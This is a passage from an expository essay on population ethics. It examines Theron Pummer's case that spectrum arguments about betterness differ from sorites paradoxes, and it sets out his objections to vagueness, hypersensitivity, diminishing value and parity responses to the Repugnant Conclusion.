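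Thomas argues more generally that every spectrum argument gives rise to a sorites. Call an intensity *super* if, for any pleasure at the top intensity, some pleasure at this intensity would be better. Given Tradeoffs and Transitivity, the second intensity is super, and whenever one intensity is super, so is the next. It follows that a barely noticeable intensity is super. Thomas thinks this paradox makes it likely that "super" is vague. Since he defined "super" in terms of "better than", he thinks "better than" is probably vague too.

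### What Pummer can concede

The argument about "super" is close to the argument without Transitivity, which Pummer already accepts is a sorites in the case of pain. So a sorites about betterness doesn't count against him. He needs to show that it is a sorites of the more puzzling kind.

Pummer's chapter doesn't discuss "outdoes", but he could accept everything Thomas proves about it. Plausibly, for an intensity to be ecstatic is just for it to be high enough. If intensity 59 is a borderline case, "ecstatic" and "not ecstatic" are two descriptions of one feeling, and so "Q outdoes P" and "Q does not outdo P" are two descriptions of one pair of pleasures. Thomas uses "ecstatic" for a range of intensities, which makes it more like "tall". That is a reason to reject the objection that ecstasy is a distinctive kind of experience that is either present or absent, like consciousness itself.

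Pummer could concede this case without changing much of his view. He expects spectrum arguments to differ from one another in content, and the "outdoes" argument would be one that allows the easy response. Thomas's example does refute the view that vagueness could not solve any spectrum argument, including versions that rely on a structural difference that all spectrum arguments share. It doesn't show that "better than" works like "outdoes", and Thomas doesn't claim that it does.

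Supervaluationism is a problem for the way Pummer states his distinction. On that theory, "this is a heap or it is not a heap" is true even of a borderline heap, because it is true on every precisification, but neither half is true. The same is true of the sea battle. So we can't tell the two kinds of indeterminacy apart just by asking whether "yes or no" is true while neither "yes" nor "no" is. Pummer has to rely on his other way of stating the distinction, that a borderline heap involves one way for things to be and a borderline case of betterness would involve two.

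Thomas anticipates part of this. He suggests that if vagueness about value were metaphysical, this wouldn't seem to undermine the vagueness view. That may be right if the view only has to explain why the premises seem true, because their near-truth could explain this whether the indeterminacy was in our words or in the world. But Pummer complains that the explanation would no longer be comforting. We would have to believe that it is indeterminate in reality itself which of two neighbouring populations has the special status, and we don't have to believe anything like that about heaps of sand.

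### Why think that betterness is different?

Pummer says his premise about betterness is plausible, but the chapter offers little argument for it beyond the comparison with heaps. Chang's chapter in the same volume, *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, provides some support. She imagines Herbert, a borderline case of baldness. If we have to classify him, and only the facts about his hair and the word "bald" are relevant, we may as well flip a coin. She then asks whether a world of ten million people with solidly middle-class lives would be improved by doubling the population and slightly lowering everyone's quality of life. People can argue about this, and a god deciding which world to create shouldn't settle it with a coin. If we stipulated an answer, the real question would still be open.

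One possible reply is that a coin flip seems wrong here only because so much is at stake. But importance alone doesn't rule out stipulation. It matters a great deal who is allowed to drive, yet we are content to set a precise legal blood alcohol limit. That stipulation can't make driving suddenly become dangerous at the limit. Betterness seems to be like the danger in this respect, since we can't make one outcome better than another by stipulating that it is.

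Chang thinks her argument also works against metaphysical indeterminacy, since she holds that we may always resolve indeterminacy arbitrarily. This is less convincing. If it is unsettled whether there will be a sea battle, guessing doesn't settle it. However, Pummer needs only the part of her argument about words.

More theoretical support comes from metaethics. Schoenfield, in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if robust moral realism is true (roughly, the view that moral facts don't depend on our attitudes or conventions), then moral vagueness must be in the world, because neither our language nor our ignorance can account for it. This would give Pummer what he needs, but only if robust realism is true and the argument works. Thomas disputes the argument and notes that the possibility of metaphysical vagueness is highly controversial. He also points out that moral vagueness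 seems commonplace. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator and at some point comes to have a higher moral status than a cat. It is hard to believe that this happens in one specific millisecond. Someone who thinks we simply have to decide where to draw that line may well think the same about populations.

The best support for Pummer's premise may be a remark by Parfit about the switches. Parfit wrote that if we draw an arbitrary line to decide which people count as Derek, our choice "cannot justify any claim about what matters." Suppose someone says that no number of lives below a "high" quality could make up for the loss of lives above it, and that "high" is vague in the way "ecstatic" is. If the boundary of "high" reflects only how we use the word, it is hard to see why it should matter so much. If it marks a real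 difference in how much lives matter, the easy response is no longer available.

A defender of vagueness could answer that "better" has many equally good candidate meanings, each with its own boundary, so we have no reason to treat one boundary as the true one. Chang reports that Thomas makes a suggestion of this kind in his chapter in the volume, where each way of making "better than" precise corresponds to a real relation in the world. But each candidate would still have a boundary somewhere, and Pummer thinks such a boundary in value is no easier to believe in when its location is left unsettled.

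## What does it cost to reject one of the steps?

Anyone who wants to keep Transitivity and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must reject either Finite Spectrum or Tradeoffs. In his second content-based disanalogy, Pummer argues that rejecting Tradeoffs is much harder to accept than rejecting the corresponding claim about sand, because rejecting Tradeoffs commits us to hypersensitivity, where a slight difference of one sort itself makes a radical difference of another sort.

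Giving up Finite Spectrum may not avoid the problem. Even if every series from very good lives to drab ones must contain a large drop in well-being, we could still build a series in which the non-evaluative facts, such as how intense people's pleasures are and how long they last, change only slightly at each step. At some step, a tiny change in pleasure would then make a large difference to well-being, which begins to look like hypersensitivity too. Pummer believes that we can rebuild the spectrum argument this way, though he doesn't show it in the chapter.

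### Cutoffs that aren't hypersensitive

Hypersensitivity would be strange. Suppose two people have behaved in almost exactly the same way, but one deserves hell instead of heaven only because they uttered one more mild obscenity. Or suppose two lives are exactly alike except for one stubbed toe, and the life without it is radically better. Pummer thinks it counts heavily against a view if it implies anything like this.

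Many sudden changes are not like this:

- **The voting age.** A day can make the difference between having the right to vote and not having it. But a day's difference in age isn't enough, because it matters only given a law about voting.
- **Dominoes.** A feather lands on one side of a balanced scale, which tips and knocks over the first of a long row of dominoes. The feather makes a large difference only by causing many other differences.
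- **Parallel lines.** A third line crosses two parallel lines at right angles. If we tilt one of the parallel lines by a single degree, the two will eventually meet. But for these lines to be parallel just is for both to cross the third at right angles. We have described one difference in two ways, so if it is large under one description, it is large under the other.

The voting example is the least convincing. The law is the same for both people, so they could still seem to differ by only a day. A better explanation may be that we created this cutoff by choosing it, which we can't do with value.

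Pummer also compares two ways of removing a brick from a building. If we pull one from the middle, the walls may shake and collapse, and nobody would find that puzzling. It would be much more puzzling if lifting one brick off the top, with all the others left in place, could turn the building into something else.

### A billion people and a trillion people

To see how rejecting Tradeoffs leads to hypersensitivity, suppose that it fails between levels 40 and 39, so that no number of people at level 39 would be better than a billion people at level 40. (The numbers are an illustration.) Pummer needs two assumptions:

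1. If everyone in a population drops from one level to the next, the difference between the two populations is slight.
2. Radically more people at the same positive level is radically better.

By (2), a trillion people at 40 would be radically better than a billion people at 40. But a trillion people at 39 would not be better than that billion, because we have supposed that no number of people at 39 would be. By (1), the trillion at 40 and the trillion at 39 differ only slightly. This is hypersensitivity, because a slight difference in well-being determines whether the trillion would be radically better than the billion or not better at all.

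We could have used a quadrillion people instead of a trillion. The more people there are at 40, the more they improve on the original billion, yet no number of people at 39 would be any improvement.

### Why sand is different

We can build an argument about sand that matches the original spectrum argument premise by premise, including Transitivity. In place of Tradeoffs, it has the premise that enough grains in a slightly flatter shape would always be heapier. Rejecting this premise would mean saying that there are two shapes, one slightly flatter than the other, such that no number of grains in the flatter shape would be heapier than a billion grains in the other.

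To derive hypersensitivity, we would also have to assume that a trillion grains would be *radically* heapier than a billion in the same shape. Pummer finds this very implausible. A larger perfect cone may be heapier than a smaller one, but it isn't clear that it is radically heapier, and adding sand to a nearly flat layer may not make it heapier at all if it stays nearly flat. Likewise, having radically more hairs in the same pattern doesn't make someone radically more hirsute.

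We could replace "heapier" with a word for something that increases with the number of grains, such as "heavier". But then enough extra sand would make up for any flattening, and it would not be absurd for a thin layer to be heavier than a cone.

This disanalogy depends on (2). If adding people to a large population were like adding sand to a flat layer, we could reject Tradeoffs as easily as its counterpart about sand.

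### One person at a time

Assumption (1) looks doubtful too, because when a trillion people each lose a little, the total loss may be enormous. Pummer agrees that it is plausible to reject (1), and replaces it with the more modest assumption that if only *one* person drops to the next level and nothing else changes, the difference between the two populations is slight.

He then breaks the step from 40 to 39 into much smaller steps. We start with the billion people at 40, lower one of them to 39, and add as many new people at 39 as we like. Then we lower a second person and add more people, and so on until nobody is left at 40. If each of these billion changes could be an improvement, Transitivity would imply that some number of people at 39 is better than the original billion at 40. Someone who denies this conclusion must say that at least one of the changes could not be an improvement, however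 many people we added.

Suppose this happens when 600 million people are still at 40 and a trillion are at 39. If we left those 600 million alone and added people at 39 until there were a quadrillion, (2) implies that the result would be radically better. But if we also lowered one of the 600 million to 39, the result would not be better than what we started with. One person's loss of a single point would cancel out the value of almost a quadrillion extra lives, each well worth living.

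Unlike the first version, this one uses Transitivity. That probably does little to weaken Pummer's argument, since the main reason to reject Tradeoffs is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping Transitivity. This version also applies (2) to a mixed population, in which the new people are slightly worse off than some of those already there. Someone could accept (2) only for populations in which everyone is equally well off, but it is hard to see why a one-point difference should matter so much here.

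### An unsettled location

Someone might accept that Tradeoffs fails somewhere but say it is indeterminate where. Pummer replies that hypersensitivity follows wherever the failure occurs, so only the location of the hypersensitivity would be indeterminate.

He compares this to a hundred possible worlds with exactly the same natural properties. Suppose someone claims that ninety-nine of them are very good and one isn't good at all. Many philosophers think this is impossible, because things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some natural way. If we add that it is indeterminate which world is the exception, we no longer have to believe that one particular world is arbitrarily different, but the original claim is just as implausible.

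The comparison isn't exact, because neighbouring populations differ a little in natural ways. Hypersensitivity conflicts only with the stronger principle that there can't be a *large* difference in value without a large natural difference. Pummer also assumes that, for each level, there is a yes-or-no answer to whether enough people at the next level down would be better. Someone who thinks "better" is vague in the same way as "heap" would deny this, so Pummer's two disanalogies aren't fully independent. Still, anyone who agrees with supervaluationists that there is a cutoff, but no determinate place where it falls, seems committed to hypersensitivity with no determinate place either.

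### Hypersensitivity by degrees

The words "slight" and "radical" are vague, and they depend on context. A stubbed toe is a slight matter in a whole life but perhaps not in the moment when it happens. Pummer therefore offers a second definition, which avoids both words. It compares two types of difference, B₁ and B₂. Value is hypersensitive to some degree when:

- a B₁-difference is no greater than a B₂-difference, but
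- a single B₁-difference makes at least as large a difference in value as any number of B₂-differences could make together.

The degree is higher if B₁ is smaller relative to B₂, and if B₂-differences could together make a larger difference in value.

In the example above, a B₁-difference is one person being at 39 instead of 40, and a B₂-difference is the existence of one extra person at 39. An extra life at 39 is a much larger difference than one point in somebody's well-being. Yet someone who rejects the step has to say that the loss of one point outweighs any number of these extra lives. If each drop were only a thousandth of a point, the degree of hypersensitivity would be higher still.

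Pummer adds that the degree may depend on where Tradeoffs fails, since extra people can plausibly add more value at high levels than at low ones. People who reject Tradeoffs therefore have a reason to put the failure low in the series. But if Tradeoffs failed at level 5, they would have to accept that some number of people at level 5 is better than ten billion people at level 100, which is almost as repugnant as the original conclusion.

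### Could extra people count for less and less?

The most direct way to avoid hypersensitivity is to deny (2). Parfit thought that each additional good life adds as much value as the one before, without limit. Chang points out that we could instead hold that each good life adds some value, but the total approaches a limit.

Suppose, for example, that the value of *n* billion people at level L is L × *n*/(*n* + 1). Then 39 billion people at level 40 have a value of 39. No number of people at level 39 could reach that value, so Tradeoffs fails. But a quadrillion people at level 40 have a value of just under 40, which is only slightly better than 39. So we can reject Tradeoffs without saying that a slight drop in well-being makes a radical difference. We also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because ten billion people at level 100 have a value of about 91, and no number of people at level 1 could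 have a value of even 1. There may still be some hypersensitivity by the second definition, but only to a very low degree, because extra lives could add so little.

Rejecting (2) implies that, once a population is large enough, it would hardly matter whether another trillion people with excellent lives existed. Some people may accept this. Pummer asks them to consider a *negative* version of the spectrum argument, which starts with ten billion people whose lives are terrible. At each step the lives become slightly less bad and the number of people grows. The conclusion is that some number of people with lives barely worse than nothing would be worse than the original ten billion. Here it is hard to deny the counterpart of (2), because a trillion people in agony seems radically worse than a billion.

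We could put a limit on the value of good lives but not on the badness of terrible ones. But Parfit argued that rejecting (2) leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Roughly, a large enough world would then be bad overall even if only one person in every ten billion suffered and everyone else had an excellent life.

There is a similar problem for the view that additional years of pain matter less and less. In his 2017 paper, Pummer uses an example from Caspar Hare in which someone has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

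| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Die immediately | Suffer for a very long time, then die |
| Second gamble | Eat a candy bar, then die | Suffer for many times as long, then die |

If the badness of pain has a limit, the suffering in the first gamble could already be so long that even a trillion times as much would be only trivially worse. The candy bar would then make the second gamble better. But Pummer thinks it virtually undeniable that the first gamble would be better if the suffering in the second were long enough.

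Diminishing value is therefore a much better answer to the positive spectrum argument than to the negative one. Pummer allows that the two arguments may differ in content in this way.

### Populations on a par

Chang thinks the chain of improvements breaks because, in some part of the series, each population is *on a par* with the one before. She illustrates parity with two New York neighbourhoods. SoHo seems neither better nor worse to live in than the Upper West Side. But they aren't equally good either, because one more coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than SoHo.

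This view has the advantage of preserving much of what made Tradeoffs attractive. A cook who has run out of vanilla can make up for it with orange essence, even if the cake is no better than usual. Similarly, Chang holds that a large enough gain in numbers can always compensate for a slight loss in quality of life, in the sense that the new population is comparable with the old one and not worse, though not always better.

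However, hypersensitivity follows as long as the trillion people at 39 are *not better* than the billion at 40, and they are not better if the two are on a par. In the case of pain, Pummer thinks it "only slightly less implausible" to call a slightly milder but vastly longer pain on a par with the original than to call it preferable.

Parity would also have to persist however many people we added. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that otherwise some larger number of people at the lower level would be better, and the series could continue. Chang accepts this and suggests that vast populations living at subsistence level have a distinctive kind of significance, which "swamps" any further increase in numbers. A billion people at subsistence would then be on a par with any larger population at that level.

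This amounts to denying (2) for lives at subsistence. If adding people at the level just above subsistence still makes things better without limit, then enough of them would be radically better than the population we started with, while the same number of people at subsistence would only be on a par with it, which is hypersensitivity again. If adding people at the higher level makes no difference either, the hypersensitivity goes away, but then a trillion of these better lives are no better than a billion.

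Chang accepts a similar claim about pain. She thinks sixty-five years of excruciating torture would be on a par with seventy years of slightly milder torture, since either would leave someone "a shell of a person". She also thinks this would remain true however many years we added, which is hard to believe if we added a trillion.

There is also some tension with Chang's own argument that neighbouring populations can't be *incomparable*. She relies on the principle that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. A trillion people at 40 are clearly comparable with a billion people at 40, so a trillion people at 39 must be comparable with that billion too. But if a small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, it is natural to doubt that it can change "radically better" to "on a par". Chang could reply that this change is less drastic, because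 things on a par are still comparable.

### *Hypersensitive Ethics*

In a 2023 *Recently Published Book Spotlight* interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pummer said that his next book would be *Hypersensitive Ethics: Much Ado About Nearly Nothing*, under contract with Oxford University Press. He had been working on the topic since at least April 2018, when he gave a talk called "Much Ado About Nearly Nothing", according to a University of St Andrews profile. The book doesn't seem to have come out yet. His page on the university's website doesn't list it among his selected publications, the newest of which is an article from July 2025.

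In the chapter, Pummer treats hypersensitivity as a serious drawback, but one we might have to accept if every alternative were worse. In the book, as he described it to the Blog of the APA, he argues that hypersensitivity doesn't exist. He thinks this supports the claim that, for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain would be worse, provided that additional pain doesn't matter less and less. He also applies the idea outside spectrum arguments. Many people believe that creating happy lives doesn't make the world better but that creating miserable lives makes it worse. If they're right, it could matter enormously whether some suffering occurs within an otherwise happy life or in a separate life of its own. But if Parfit was right about personal identity, the underlying difference between one life and two can be slight, and a slight difference can't by itself matter enormously.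 Pummer concludes that we would then have to give up this belief about creating lives, though he notes that indeterminacy complicates the argument.
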